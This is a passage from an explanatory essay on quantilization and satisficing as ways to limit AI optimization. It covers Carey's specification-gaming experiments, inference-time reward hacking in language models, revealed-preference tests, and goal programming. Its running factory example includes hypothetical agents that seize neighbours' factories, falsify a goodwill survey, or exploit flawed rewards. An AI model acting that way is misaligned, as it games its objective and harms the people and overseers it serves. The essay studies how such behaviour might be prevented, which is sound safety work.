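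Quantilization is therefore also a kind of maximization. The quantilizer maximizes expected utility over all the ways it could randomize, subject to a cap on how much more likely it can be than the reference process to take any given action. Only this cap limits its optimization.

### How hidden costs determine the best q

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) uses the bound to calculate the minimum true value a designer is guaranteed. He divides an action's true value into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and a hidden reward, which the designer left out. If hidden rewards are never positive and the average hidden loss from ordinary conduct is at most k, a quantilizer's true value is at least its explicit value minus k/q.

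The table applies this to the factory, supposing that the manager's ordinary conduct has hidden costs averaging as much as 1.5 widgets a day.

| q | Small batch | Normal batch | Gamble | Seizure | Mean output | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.857 | 0.141 | 0.0014 | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 12.7 | 9.7 |
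| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 21.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 110.7 | −39.3 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 999 | −501 |

At q = 1 the agent imitates the manager. The best guarantee comes from discarding only the small batch, which is barely better than imitation. But if the owner believed that hidden costs averaged at most 0.5 widgets a day, the best guarantee would come from q = 0.001, where the agent always seizes the factories. The seizure would then seem to cost at most 500 widgets and bring in 999. A designer who chooses q this way has no protection against a bad estimate of k.

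In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) proposes setting q from a bound on how well the utility function generalizes beyond the cases where the designer knows it is accurate. The agent would then optimize less in unfamiliar situations, where its estimates are less reliable.

The bound also fails if ordinary conduct has hidden benefits. Suppose the utility function omits both the training that apprentices get from each small batch, worth 10 widgets, and the pollution from each normal batch, which does 5 widgets' worth of harm. The manager runs small batches 30% of the time and normal batches 60% of the time, so the hidden effects average out to zero. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 never runs a small batch and runs a normal one 80% of the time, so it causes an average hidden loss of 4 widgets, whereas the bound would allow at most twice the manager's average loss,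 which is zero.

Carey works out what remains of the guarantee in such cases. If no hidden benefit exceeds c, the guarantee falls by a further (1/q − 1)c, which is 10 widgets in this example. If hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation guarantees anything. If losses are limited but benefits are not, either imitating or maximizing gives the best guarantee, and quantilizing gives a worse one. Taylor's result is therefore strongest for tasks where the main danger is a harm the designer forgot, and weaker where people's ordinary actions do large amounts of good and harm that happen to balance.

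### Where a trusted reference distribution comes from

MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to perform them. For example, an AI system that had to reduce cancer rates might find that it could do so by increasing deaths from another illness. A quantilizer with a moderate q would almost never try this if people would almost never try it.

The same reasoning offers an answer to Armstrong's argument that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer, because building a maximizer isn't a good way to quantilize. If the human manager would hand the factory over to a maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would do so at most twice in a million.

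These figures depend on the distribution being accurate about very rare events. A designer who watched the manager for 500 days would probably never see a seizure, and would have to rely on a model to estimate the chance of one. If the model puts that chance at 1% when the truth is 0.1%, the quantilizer can seize the factories 2% of the time and still satisfy the bound calculated from the model.

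A uniform distribution needs no data, but it is rarely safe. Most random action sequences achieve nothing, so the agent would need a tiny q to do anything useful, and a tiny q permits a huge multiple of the reference cost. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result about quantilizers only for uniform distributions. In the Pac-Man example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 and a uniform distribution favours escape under four utility assignments and death under two.

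The tendency can disappear with other distributions. Suppose the reference player dies 90% of the time and gets each fruit 5% of the time. The same quantilizer then dies with a probability of at least 0.8 under all six assignments. Dying this often is bad play in Pac-Man, but it is what the owner wants if "death" means letting the owner switch the agent off. If a reference process reliably accepts being switched off, a quantilizer with a moderate q will usually accept it too, whatever its utility function.

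Rare catastrophes that are already in the distribution remain a problem. The seizure ranks first by expected utility, so every quantilizer might choose it, and reducing q makes that more likely. A quantilizer also can't be both very capable and close to ordinary human behavior. If one human attempt in a million would cure a disease, an agent needs a q of about one in a million to succeed reliably, and the bound then allows a million times the expected harm of a human attempt.

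### Quantilizing one step at a time

A plan often consists of many decisions, and quantilizing each one separately weakens the bound. At every step, an action's probability can rise by a factor of 1/q. Over T steps, the probability of a whole sequence can rise by

(1/q)ᵀ

which is 1,024 when q is 0.5 and T is 10.

For example, suppose taking over the neighbours' supplier requires ten particular purchases on ten successive days. Each purchase is innocent by itself, and the manager makes it with probability one half, independently of the others, so the manager completes the sequence by accident about once in 1,024 attempts. If the purchase ranks above the alternative every day, an agent that quantilizes each day with q = 0.5 is certain to make all ten. An agent that quantilizes once over complete ten-day plans, with the same q, completes the sequence with probability at most 2/1,024, or about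 0.2%.

Step-by-step quantilizing is safe enough when the harm on each day depends only on that day's action and earlier actions don't change later circumstances. Each day's expected harm is then at most 1/q times the manager's, and so is the total. The danger comes from harm that depends on a combination of steps. A designer would have to rule out such combinations in advance, but the bound was attractive because it didn't require knowing which actions were harmful.

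Quantilizing complete plans often performs worse than quantilizing each action separately. A sequence whose every action is in the top half is much rarer under the reference distribution than a sequence that is in the top half overall, and it often achieves more. The agent also needs a reference distribution over complete plans and has to rank them before it starts.

### Discarding the very top

If the worst plans have the highest scores, a designer might want to exclude them. Altair (2023), in *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, asks why an agent shouldn't sample actions between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or just take the action at the 99th.

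This works well in the factory example. If the agent discards the top 1% of the reference distribution and samples from the rest of the top half, it never seizes the neighbouring factories. It gambles 18% of the time, runs a normal batch 82% of the time and averages 10.7 widgets. The limit on other harm rises only slightly, from 2 to 2.04 (1/0.49) times the manager's.

But the cut removes the seizure only because the seizure produces so many widgets. Suppose the agent could dump its waste in a river and average 11 widgets. The cut would leave this plan in, because it would rank between the normal batch and the gamble. According to one reply to *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, the proposal is acceptable when the designer knows that most of the disastrous plans are at the extreme top. The ordinary quantilizer is designed without assuming which plans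 are harmful, so there is no reason to discard the highest-ranked ones. According to another reply, cutting off the top can also be optimal if the utility function's accuracy falls faster the further the agent moves from ordinary conduct.

An agent that always takes the 99th-percentile action loses more of the protection. In the factory, that action is the gamble, so the agent gambles every day, about ten times as often as the manager. With millions of possible actions, one action may have a reference probability of one in a million, and an agent that always takes it can have a million times the manager's expected cost. A fixed percentile might still be the best choice if the designer knew the exact distribution of errors in the utility function, but the calculation can be sensitive to small mistakes about that distribution.

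The replies also include a warning that a chain of a hundred 99th-percentile actions is very different from a 99th-percentile policy. If an agent sampled each of a hundred actions from the top 1%, the factor (1/q)ᵀ would be 10²⁰⁰, which is too large to give any protection.

### Experiments

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the agent's reward differed from what the designer wanted. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the human demonstrations that scored best on this flawed reward.

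| Task | Reward given to the agent | What the designer wanted | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position far to the right | Reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | Leaning forward | Stay upright and travel far | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Score in the game | A high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Agents trained to maximize the flawed reward exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents every time.

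The quantilizers compared less favourably with plain imitation. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly outperformed imitation, but those with a larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although the paper's abstract says quantilization outperforms the baselines. Video Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee, because trapping the ball could only lower the true score.

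One possible reason is a lack of data. The top 1% of demonstrations is about 38 runs for Hopper and only about four for Video Pinball. The guarantee applies to an agent that samples from the true top fraction, but Carey's agents had to approximate that fraction from a limited number of examples. With only five training runs for each agent, the experiments support quantilizing over maximizing a bad objective, but they give little reason to prefer it to imitating people. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

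More recent experiments test related methods on large language models, using a model's ordinary answers as the reference distribution. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies systems that generate several answers and select one that scores highly on a learned reward model. Past a point called the hacking threshold, selecting more strongly for this score lowers the answers' true quality, so the paper's method is meant to stop there. In a toy example where the true reward is known, the method finds the threshold exactly. Choosing where to stop resembles choosing q, except that the designer needs some information about true quality.

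*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) changes the scores instead of keeping the selection close to the model's ordinary answers. It subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers whose quality is uncertain, then selects the answer with the highest adjusted score. The penalty is learned from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested on harder mathematics and unrelated reasoning tasks. The penalty is a second criterion built into the objective, and it can only guard against bad answers that the uncertainty estimate identifies. The quantilizer's bound also covers harms that nobody has thought to measure, provided they are rare in the reference distribution.

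## What choices alone can reveal about satisficing

The factory's owner may not know how the agent works inside, perhaps because another company built it, and may see only which plan it carries out from each list of available plans. Economists call inference from such records revealed preference. An observer collects an agent's choices from many menus (sets of available options) and asks which decision rules could have produced them.

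### The test for maximization

Let c(A) be the option an agent chooses from menu A. If the agent maximizes a fixed ranking without ties, its choices meet a consistency condition that economists call condition α, or contraction consistency:

If every option in A is also in B, and c(B) is in A, then c(A) = c(B)

So removing options the agent didn't choose never changes its choice. If it runs a normal batch when all four plans are available, it also runs one when the only alternative is the gamble.

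Condition α is also sufficient when the observer knows what the agent chooses from every menu. Say that x beats y if the agent chooses x from the menu {x, y}. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Then any option the agent chose from {x, y, z} would lose to one of the others in a pair, which condition α forbids. The pairwise choices therefore rank the options. Condition α also requires an option chosen from a larger menu to beat every other member of that menu in a pair, so the agent always chooses the top-ranked member.

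### How a satisficer passes the test

Suppose the agent is really a satisficer with an expected-utility threshold of 10, and it always considers the small batch first, then the normal batch, then the seizure.

| Available plans | Choice |
|---|---|
| Small batch, normal batch | Normal batch |
| Small batch, seizure | Seizure |
| Normal batch, seizure | Normal batch |
| All three | Normal batch |

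These choices meet condition α. An agent that maximizes a function assigning 2 to the normal batch, 1 to the seizure and 0 to the small batch would make the same choices. But this agent chooses the normal batch over the seizure only because it considers the normal batch earlier, and it would seize the factories if a software update reversed the order. From the choices alone, the owner might wrongly conclude that the agent would rather not take other people's factories.

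The same thing happens with any number of options. If we rank the acceptable options in search order and put the unacceptable ones below them, the first acceptable option on any menu is the highest-ranked one. The agent needs a further rule for menus with no acceptable option. In *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006), the satisficer takes the last option it sees from such a menu, so the unacceptable options are ranked in reverse search order. Unlike the indicator function of the acceptable set, this ranking predicts a single choice from every menu.

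If the search order is fixed, satisficing looks exactly like maximizing. Allowing the order to vary without restriction creates the opposite problem: no set of choices could refute satisficing, because an observer can explain any choices by supposing that every option is acceptable and that the agent happened to consider the chosen one first. *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) points out that satisficing has testable implications for ordinary choice data only if the order never changes.

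### Shuffling the list

An owner who controls the order in which the agent sees its plans can learn more. Rubinstein and Salant treat a choice as a response to a list instead of a set. Their main axiom is partition independence. Suppose a list is cut in two, the agent chooses from each part, and it then chooses between the two winners, presented in their original order. The axiom requires this final choice to match the agent's choice from the whole list.

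They prove that an agent satisfies this axiom exactly when it maximizes a ranking, possibly with ties, and breaks ties by list position. For each group of tied options, it must always take the first one listed or always take the last.

A satisficer has two such groups. It takes the first acceptable option, or the last option if none is acceptable. A maximizer without ties ignores position. If the owner lists the seizure above the normal batch, the satisficer switches to the seizure, while a maximizer that prefers the normal batch keeps choosing it.

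Varied lists show which plans are acceptable, but they don't determine the threshold. In the factory, any threshold above 9 and no higher than 10.45 gives the same acceptable set. The owner also can't learn the agent's preferences among acceptable plans from the lists, such as whether it would rather have 999 widgets than 10.45. Partition independence doesn't establish satisficing by itself, since an agent with five groups of tied options also meets that condition.

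Rubinstein and Salant describe both the ranking and the tie-breaking rule as unique. However, a tie-breaking rule has no effect on an option that isn't tied with another. If an agent has only two plans, one acceptable and one not, it makes the same choice whichever plan comes first, just as a maximizer would.

If the observer cannot see the order of the options, the best available record may be the set of options that the agent chooses from a menu under at least one order. Rubinstein and Salant show that for any agent satisfying partition independence, these sets obey the weak axiom of revealed preference. The axiom concerns two options, a and b, that appear on both of two menus. If the agent sometimes chooses a from the first menu and b from the second, it must also sometimes choose a from the second. A maximizer that is indifferent between some options also obeys this axiom, so the observer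 again cannot distinguish the satisficer from a maximizer.

### Recording provisional choices

Another approach is to observe how the agent's provisional choice changes as it thinks. *Search, choice, and revealed preference* (Caplin and Dean, 2011) analyses such data. It begins with an agent that examines options one at a time, remembers them all and always holds the best so far. If this agent replaces y with x, it must prefer x, because it had already examined y. Leaving ties aside, the data fit this model exactly when the preferences inferred this way contain no cycles. An agent that moved from the small batch to the normal batch and back again would not fit the model.

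With a threshold added, the agent stops as soon as it finds an acceptable option, and examines the whole menu if there isn't one. Its final choice of one option over another now also reveals which it prefers, if at least one of the two is below the threshold. The data fit this model if and only if the comparisons from replacements and final choices, taken together, contain no cycles.

These conditions help to sort the options:

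- If the agent holds an option and later replaces it, that option is below the threshold, since an acceptable one would have ended the search.
- If the agent finally settles on an option known to be below the threshold, every option it passed over on that menu is below the threshold too.
- If the agent finally chooses x over y on one menu and y over x on another, both are acceptable. Otherwise each choice would reveal a preference, and the two would contradict each other.

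An option that none of these rules covers may fall on either side of the threshold.

The satisficer in the three-plan example holds the small batch, switches to the normal batch and stops. An agent that examined all three plans and preferred the normal batch would leave the same record. Provisional choices therefore don't distinguish the two unless the search order sometimes changes or the observer already knows what the agent values. For example, an owner who knows that the agent values every widget can tell that it stopped before reaching the best plan.

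The model also predicts how defaults affect choices, and an observer can test this without recording provisional choices. Suppose the agent always examines its current plan first. If that plan is acceptable, the agent keeps it whatever else is available. If it is unacceptable, making it the default does not affect the final choice. If making a plan the default only slightly raised the chance that the agent kept it, that would count against the model, at least for an agent with a constant threshold.

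### How often the agent chooses each option

An observer may also see many choices from the same menu. *Satisficing and stochastic choice* (Aguiar, Boccardi Chalela and Dean, 2016) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for choice frequencies to fit a satisficer with fixed preferences and a search order that may change at random. In this model, choices can be random only among options that are "always chosen", and all other choices must be consistent with ordinary maximization.

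An option is "always chosen" here if, for every menu that includes it, the agent sometimes chooses it. If any plan might come first in the search, every acceptable plan is always chosen in this sense, because the agent takes it whenever it comes first. With a threshold of 10, the factory agent would vary among the normal batch, the gamble and the seizure, and would never run a small batch when any of those three was available.

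With a threshold of 100, only the seizure is acceptable. The agent chooses it whenever it is on the menu, and otherwise examines every plan and takes the best. A widget maximizer would make the same choice on every menu. Under random search, choices can therefore reveal a satisficer only if at least two options are acceptable, so they cannot distinguish an agent with a very high threshold from a maximizer.

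Aguiar and colleagues also consider the case where the probabilities of the search orders are the same for every menu. Each search order corresponds to a ranking, as in the three-plan example, so satisficing becomes a special case of random utility, in which an agent draws a ranking at random and maximizes it. An agent with fixed preferences and a random search order can therefore produce the same choice frequencies as one whose tastes change from day to day.

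Under random utility, adding an option to a menu cannot raise the chance that the agent chooses one of the others. Rubinstein and Salant call this monotonicity, and a survey they ran suggests that people may violate it. They asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal with seven recommended papers and time to read only three. The first paper was on 79% of the students' reading lists, the fourth on 39% and the fifth on 14%. About a fifth of the students picked the first, middle and last papers. If people sample longer lists in the same way, adding two papers would put the fifth in the middle and make an editor more likely to read and publish it. The survey didn't test a longer list, but it gives some reason to doubt that search order is independent of the menu.

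### Thresholds that change

So far the threshold has been the same for every menu. Suppose it can vary, and the observer sees C(A), the whole set of options that the agent finds acceptable on menu A. If the agent were a maximizer that allowed ties, these sets would meet two conditions whenever A is a smaller menu contained in B:

- Condition α: an option in A that is acceptable on B is also acceptable on A.
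- Condition β: if x and y are both in A, x is acceptable on A and y is acceptable on B, then x is acceptable on B.

Caplin and Dean mention a model by Christopher Tyson in which the threshold falls as the menu grows, perhaps because the options on a long menu are harder to compare. Suppose the factory agent requires an average of 12 widgets when choosing between two plans, but only 10 when choosing among four. The normal batch is then acceptable among all four plans but not when the gamble is the only alternative, so condition α fails. Condition β still holds, because an option that meets the higher threshold on the small menu also meets the lower one on the large menu.

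A threshold that rises with the size of the menu has the opposite effect. Suppose the threshold is 10 with two plans and 11 with three. The normal batch and the gamble are both acceptable when they are the only plans, but adding the small batch makes the normal batch unacceptable, so condition β fails while condition α holds. Monotonicity can also fail. If the agent searches the plans in random order, with every order equally likely, adding the small batch raises the probability that it gambles from one half to one, even though it never chooses the small batch.

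Manzini, Mariotti and Tyson, in *Two-stage threshold representations*, study an agent that first keeps the options above a menu-dependent threshold and then maximizes a second criterion. An observer can test this procedure from the final choices alone. The choices sometimes imply that one option passed the first stage where another failed, and they are consistent with the procedure if and only if these implications contain no cycles.

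The threshold might also vary at random even when the menu stays the same. In *Satisficing with a variable threshold* (Kovach and Ülkü, 2020), the agent draws a threshold, goes down a list in order and takes the first option that meets it. If no option does, the agent chooses nothing. Suppose the list is the small batch, the normal batch and the gamble, and the threshold is equally likely to be 8, 10 or 11.

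| Available plans | Small batch | Normal batch | Gamble | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Normal batch, gamble | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Small batch, normal batch | 1/3 | 1/3 | – | 1/3 |

Single choices can now violate condition α. For example, the agent might run a small batch on Monday, when all three plans are available, and a normal batch on Tuesday, when the gamble is no longer available. But the choice frequencies satisfy monotonicity, because for any given threshold, removing other plans never makes the first acceptable plan unacceptable.

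Kovach and Ülkü characterize their model with two axioms and find that, in general, choices reveal its components only partly. The factory owner could offer the agent one plan at a time and see how often it accepts. It would accept the small batch a third of the time, the normal batch two thirds of the time and the gamble always. The owner could infer that the threshold falls between 9 and 10.45 a third of the time, but not that it is 10 on those days. The agent would also accept the seizure every time, so the owner couldn't tell from these tests whether it values the seizure more than the gamble.

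### The experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin

To test satisficing on people, Caplin, Dean and Martin chose options whose value nobody would dispute. Each option was an amount of money, written as a sum that participants had to work out. Because students made almost no mistakes with sums in figures, the researchers wrote them in words. The sums had either three or seven additions and subtractions, and each menu had 10, 20 or 40 options, which made six conditions. The values ranged up to $35 and averaged about $4. Participants saw a graph of this distribution in advance, so they didn't need to search to learn what values to expect.

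In the ordinary version of the task, 22 New York University undergraduates made 657 choices without a time limit. At the end, the researchers drew two rounds at random and paid each student the value of the options chosen, plus $10 for attending.

A second version recorded provisional choices from 76 students on 1,066 menus. Each round began with an option worth $0 selected, and students could switch to another option at any time within two minutes. The computer picked a moment at random, more likely early than late, and the option selected at that moment became the student's choice for the round. Students didn't learn which moment counted until the round was over, so they had an incentive to always keep the best option they had found so far selected. In a survey afterward, 58 of the 76 said directly that they had done so.

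The table shows how often students missed the best option, and the estimated value at which they stopped searching.

| Options | Operations per sum | Missed the best, ordinary task | Missed the best, recorded task | Stopping value, ordinary task | Stopping value, recorded task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 11% | $10.05 | $10.17 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | 47% | $8.41 | $6.34 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | 26% | $11.73 | $11.22 |
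| 20 | 7 | 56% | 59% | $8.39 | $8.92 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | 38% | $16.38 | $15.15 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | 81% | $10.39 | $10.07 |

In the ordinary task, students missed the best option in almost 38% of rounds and gave up an average of $3.12. When they chose among 40 long sums, the average loss was $7.12.

The provisional choices supported one-at-a-time search. For almost 70% of students, more than nine switches in ten were to a more valuable option. The researchers kept the 68 students whose switches fitted this pattern clearly better than random clicking would, and estimated a stopping value v* for each condition. They assumed that all students in a condition shared this value, apart from normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $1, so the probability of stopping at an option worth v was

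Φ(v − v*)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A student holding an option worth exactly v* would stop half the time, and one holding an option worth a dollar more would stop 84% of the time.

In the recorded task, a fixed stopping value correctly classified 78% to 90% of the decisions to stop or continue, depending on the condition, compared with 50% for a random rule. The shared value matched some students' decisions very poorly. The estimates in the table leave out students whose decisions the value described no better than chance.

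Longer sums lowered the stopping value in every condition. All the paper's estimates agree on this, although its introduction states the reverse. Larger menus generally raised the stopping value, although in the ordinary task with long sums it was almost the same for 10 options as for 20.

A maximizer's best stopping value, like the seller's threshold earlier, also falls as options take more effort to examine, but it doesn't depend on the number of options. For a student who wanted as much money as possible net of effort, the ordinary task's stopping values for short sums would be optimal only if working out each sum took effort worth about 32 cents on a menu of 10 and 6 cents on a menu of 40, although the sums were equally hard on both.

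Caplin and colleagues suggest that students may have been using a rule of thumb from everyday life, where looking at more of a large menu helps people learn what is available. Part of the rise may come from the method, which counts a student as still searching only if a switch follows. A longer menu offers more chances to find something better and switch.

The recorded task also tests whether students searched optimally. Each second of search was less likely than the one before to affect the payment, so an optimal searcher would have lowered their stopping value during the round. The researchers found no evidence that students did this. The result fits Simon's view of satisficing as a rule that works tolerably in many settings, but it could also mean that students didn't understand the incentive.

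Some other explanations fit less well. If students had searched for a fixed time, those who found a good option early would have kept looking, but they stopped sooner. If they had examined every option and made arithmetic mistakes, they would have switched to worse options more often than they did. Even with the size of the mistakes fitted to the data, this explanation predicts that students would miss the best of 40 long sums 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time.

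Search order also affected the results. About 53% of students in the recorded task tended to work down the screen, and they were less likely to find the best option when it was near the bottom. In another experiment, where the sums varied in length, students tended to examine short sums before long ones.

A record of clicks doesn't show whether a student examined an option and rejected it or never looked at it. Eye-tracking can help. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) used it to follow people choosing under time pressure from menus of different sizes. People were good at picking the best of the options they had looked at, but their rule for when to stop searching combined features of satisficing and optimal search. They also looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices towards the options shown there.

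## Satisficing on several criteria

The students in those experiments only had to compare amounts of money. A factory owner who wants both widgets and good relations with the neighbours has to compare plans on two criteria, and may have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. Suppose a survey of the neighbours gives each plan a goodwill score out of 20.

| Plan | Mean output | Goodwill |
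|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 9 | 16 |
| Normal batch | 10.45 | 13 |
| Gamble | 12 | 9 |
| Seizure | 999 | 0 |

Let fᵢ(x) be the value of plan x on criterion i, and tᵢ the aspiration level for that criterion. With k criteria, the acceptable set is

S = {x : f₁(x) ≥ t₁, …, fₖ(x) ≥ tₖ}

If the owner aspires to 10 widgets and 10 points of goodwill, written (10, 10), only the normal batch is acceptable. Nobody has to decide how many widgets a point of goodwill is worth, because the agent checks each criterion against its own threshold. Changing the units of one criterion therefore doesn't affect the acceptable set, as long as the designer converts the threshold too.

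An agent that adds the criteria together needs an exchange rate between them, such as v widgets for each point of goodwill. If it maximizes the total, it seizes the neighbouring factories when v is below about 62 and runs a small batch when v is higher. No value of v makes it run a normal batch, although that plan is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no available plan is better on one criterion without being worse on another.

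The aspirations can also conflict. With (12, 16), each level is attainable separately, but no plan reaches both. The agent could lower a level, as Simon's chooser does, but it has to decide which one. Lowering the goodwill level to 9 admits the gamble, and lowering the output level to 9 admits the small batch. The owner's priorities determine this choice, though they didn't matter while a plan could meet both levels.

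### Goal programming

Goal programming handles such conflicts by minimizing the shortfalls. *Goal Programming* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2010) traces the method to a 1955 paper in which Charnes, Cooper and a co-author worked out a formula for executive pay at a division of General Electric. Charnes and Cooper named the method in 1961, when they used it to find a compromise between constraints that no solution could satisfy together.

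For each goal, the planner introduces two deviation variables, nᵢ for the shortfall and pᵢ for the surplus. Neither can be negative, at most one is above zero, and

fᵢ(x) + nᵢ − pᵢ = tᵢ

If the owner wants at least tᵢ, only the shortfall is unwanted. If the owner wants at most tᵢ, only the surplus is unwanted, and if the owner wants exactly tᵢ, both are. Since widgets and goodwill have different units, planners often divide each deviation by its target. With aspirations of (12, 16), the shortfalls are as follows.

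| Plan | Output shortfall | Goodwill shortfall | Sum | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 25% | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Normal batch | 12.9% | 18.8% | 31.7% | 18.8% |
| Gamble | 0 | 43.8% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Seizure | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three classic forms of goal programming each choose a different plan:

- Weighted goal programming minimizes the weighted sum of the shortfalls. With equal weights, it selects the small batch.
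- Minimax goal programming minimizes the largest weighted shortfall. With equal weights, it selects the normal batch.
- Lexicographic goal programming minimizes the shortfall on the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break ties. If output comes first, the gamble and the seizure tie, and goodwill decides in favour of the gamble.

All three optimize a transformed objective. Because tᵢ − nᵢ equals min(fᵢ(x), tᵢ), the weighted form maximizes

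(w₁/t₁) min(f₁(x), t₁) + … + (wₖ/tₖ) min(fₖ(x), tₖ)

where wᵢ is the weight on goal i. This is a weighted sum of the criteria with each one capped at its aspiration level. Exchange rates therefore return as soon as a goal is out of reach. With equal weights and aspirations of (12, 16), missing the output goal by one widget costs as much as missing the goodwill goal by 1.33 points. Since f₁ is a mean, the cap applies after averaging, so this rule can violate the independence axiom for the same reason as an agent that ranks plans by their shortfall in expected utility.

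The minimax form maximizes the negative of the largest weighted shortfall. The lexicographic form minimizes shortfalls in order of priority. For a finite set of plans, putting a large enough weight on the top goal leads to the same choice. In the example, weighting output twice as heavily as goodwill is enough. When the criteria vary continuously, there may be no utility function that reproduces the whole ordering, because even the smallest gain on the top goal outweighs any loss on the others.

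This strict priority can make lower-priority goals irrelevant. If the owner raises the output goal to 20, only seizing the factories meets it, so the agent seizes them whatever the goodwill score. González-Pachón and Romero cite a check of more than twenty published applications, all but one of which had at least one priority level that did not affect the result.

The weighted form has the opposite weakness to the minimax form. It gives the best total but can sacrifice one goal almost entirely, whereas the minimax form protects the worst-served goal, sometimes at a high cost to the rest. Planners can compromise by minimizing

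(1 − λ) × largest shortfall + λ × sum of shortfalls

for some λ between 0 and 1. In the example, this selects the normal batch when λ is below about 0.48 and the small batch when it is higher.

### When every goal is met

Suppose the aspirations are (10, 10) again, and the agent considers two new plans, with results (10, 10) and (14, 13). The second plan is better on both criteria, but neither plan has a shortfall, so all three forms of goal programming rank the plans equally. A program may return whichever it finds first. Ogryczak (2001), in *On goal programming formulations of the reference point method*, traces this to classical goal programming's assumption that no result is better than the aspiration levels.

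When goals are out of reach, the minimax form can also accept a plan that is worse than another on one criterion and better on none. With aspirations of (20, 20), plans yielding (10, 5) and (18, 5) both have a largest shortfall of 75%, so the agent may choose the first even though the second yields eight more widgets.

*Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support* (Ogryczak and Lahoda, 1992) reports that specialists in decisions with several criteria have strongly criticized goal programming for allowing inefficient solutions. González-Pachón and Romero think the critics exaggerate the problem, since a planner can ensure efficiency by adding a final priority level that maximizes the wanted surpluses. They also mention engineering problems where efficient designs are very unstable, so a planner might reasonably prefer a stable but inefficient design.

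Choosing between (10, 10) and (14, 13) resembles choosing between written offers of $150,000 and $160,000 for a house. Anyone who thinks it irrational to take the lower offer will want the agent to have a reason to prefer (14, 13). Adding the final priority level gives the agent that reason, but also makes it maximize surpluses.

### Wierzbicki's reference-point method

Andrzej Wierzbicki built this further optimization into the method from the start. His *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (1980) describes a hypothetical organization where a boss sets aspiration levels and a perfectly diligent staff prepares plans. If the staff can't reach the levels, it gets as close to them as possible. If it can only just reach them, it proposes a plan that matches them exactly. If it can exceed them, it keeps improving the plan until no criterion can rise without another falling.

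This last case departs from Simon's model. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, says that a staff following Simon's model would stop work once it had met the targets. He calls his own version "quasi-satisficing".

The staff maximizes an achievement function, which in its simplest form is

σ(x) = min over i of [fᵢ(x) − tᵢ] + ε Σ [fᵢ(x) − tᵢ]

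where ε is a small positive number. With aspirations of (10, 10) and ε = 0.01, the plan yielding (10, 10) scores 0. The plan yielding (14, 13) exceeds the aspirations by 4 and 3, so it scores 3 + 0.01 × 7 = 3.07, and the agent chooses it.

A plan that maximizes σ is always Pareto-efficient. Suppose plan y is at least as good as plan x on every criterion and better on one. Then y's minimum is at least as high as x's and its sum is strictly higher, so σ(y) > σ(x) and x can't maximize σ. Without the sum, the agent would be indifferent between (13, 13) and (14, 13), which both have a minimum surplus of 3. Wierzbicki warns that methods using only the minimum need extreme care for this reason.

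The boss can direct the staff by changing the aspirations. Setting them at (10.45, 13), with ε = 0.01, makes the agent run a normal batch, which no weighted sum of output and goodwill could do. Wierzbicki shows that the boss can obtain any efficient plan this way, provided that the plan doesn't pass up a trade in which the gain on one criterion is more than 1 + 1/ε times the loss on any other.

In the factory, the seizure yields 988.55 more widgets than the normal batch and 13 fewer points of goodwill, or about 76 widgets per point lost. With ε = 0.01 the limit is 101 widgets per point, and an agent with aspirations of (10, 10) runs a normal batch, which scores 0.48 against −0.21 for the seizure. With ε = 0.02 the limit drops to 51, and the same agent chooses the seizure, which scores 9.58 against 0.52 for the normal batch. At this ε, the agent seizes the factories whatever its aspirations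 are, because every other plan gives up more than 51 widgets for each point of goodwill it saves.

There are two ways to avoid this. Wierzbicki recommends first converting the criteria to comparable scales, for example by dividing each surplus by the largest one available. The seizure's 989 surplus widgets then count as 1, which is too little to make up for its lack of goodwill at any ε. Alternatively, the agent can minimize all shortfalls first and then maximize surpluses. Ogryczak shows that such an agent always prefers a small improvement on a missed goal to any improvement on a goal already met.

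Neither remedy stops the agent from optimizing past the aspirations. Suppose a plan to seize the factories and falsify the survey appeared to yield (999, 14). This plan scores higher than (14, 13) on both criteria, so an agent that always chooses an efficient plan can't choose (14, 13) while this plan is available. A goal-programming agent is indifferent between the two and might choose either. Pareto efficiency helps the owner only if the criteria measure what the owner cares about.

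### Keeping expected totals inside a region

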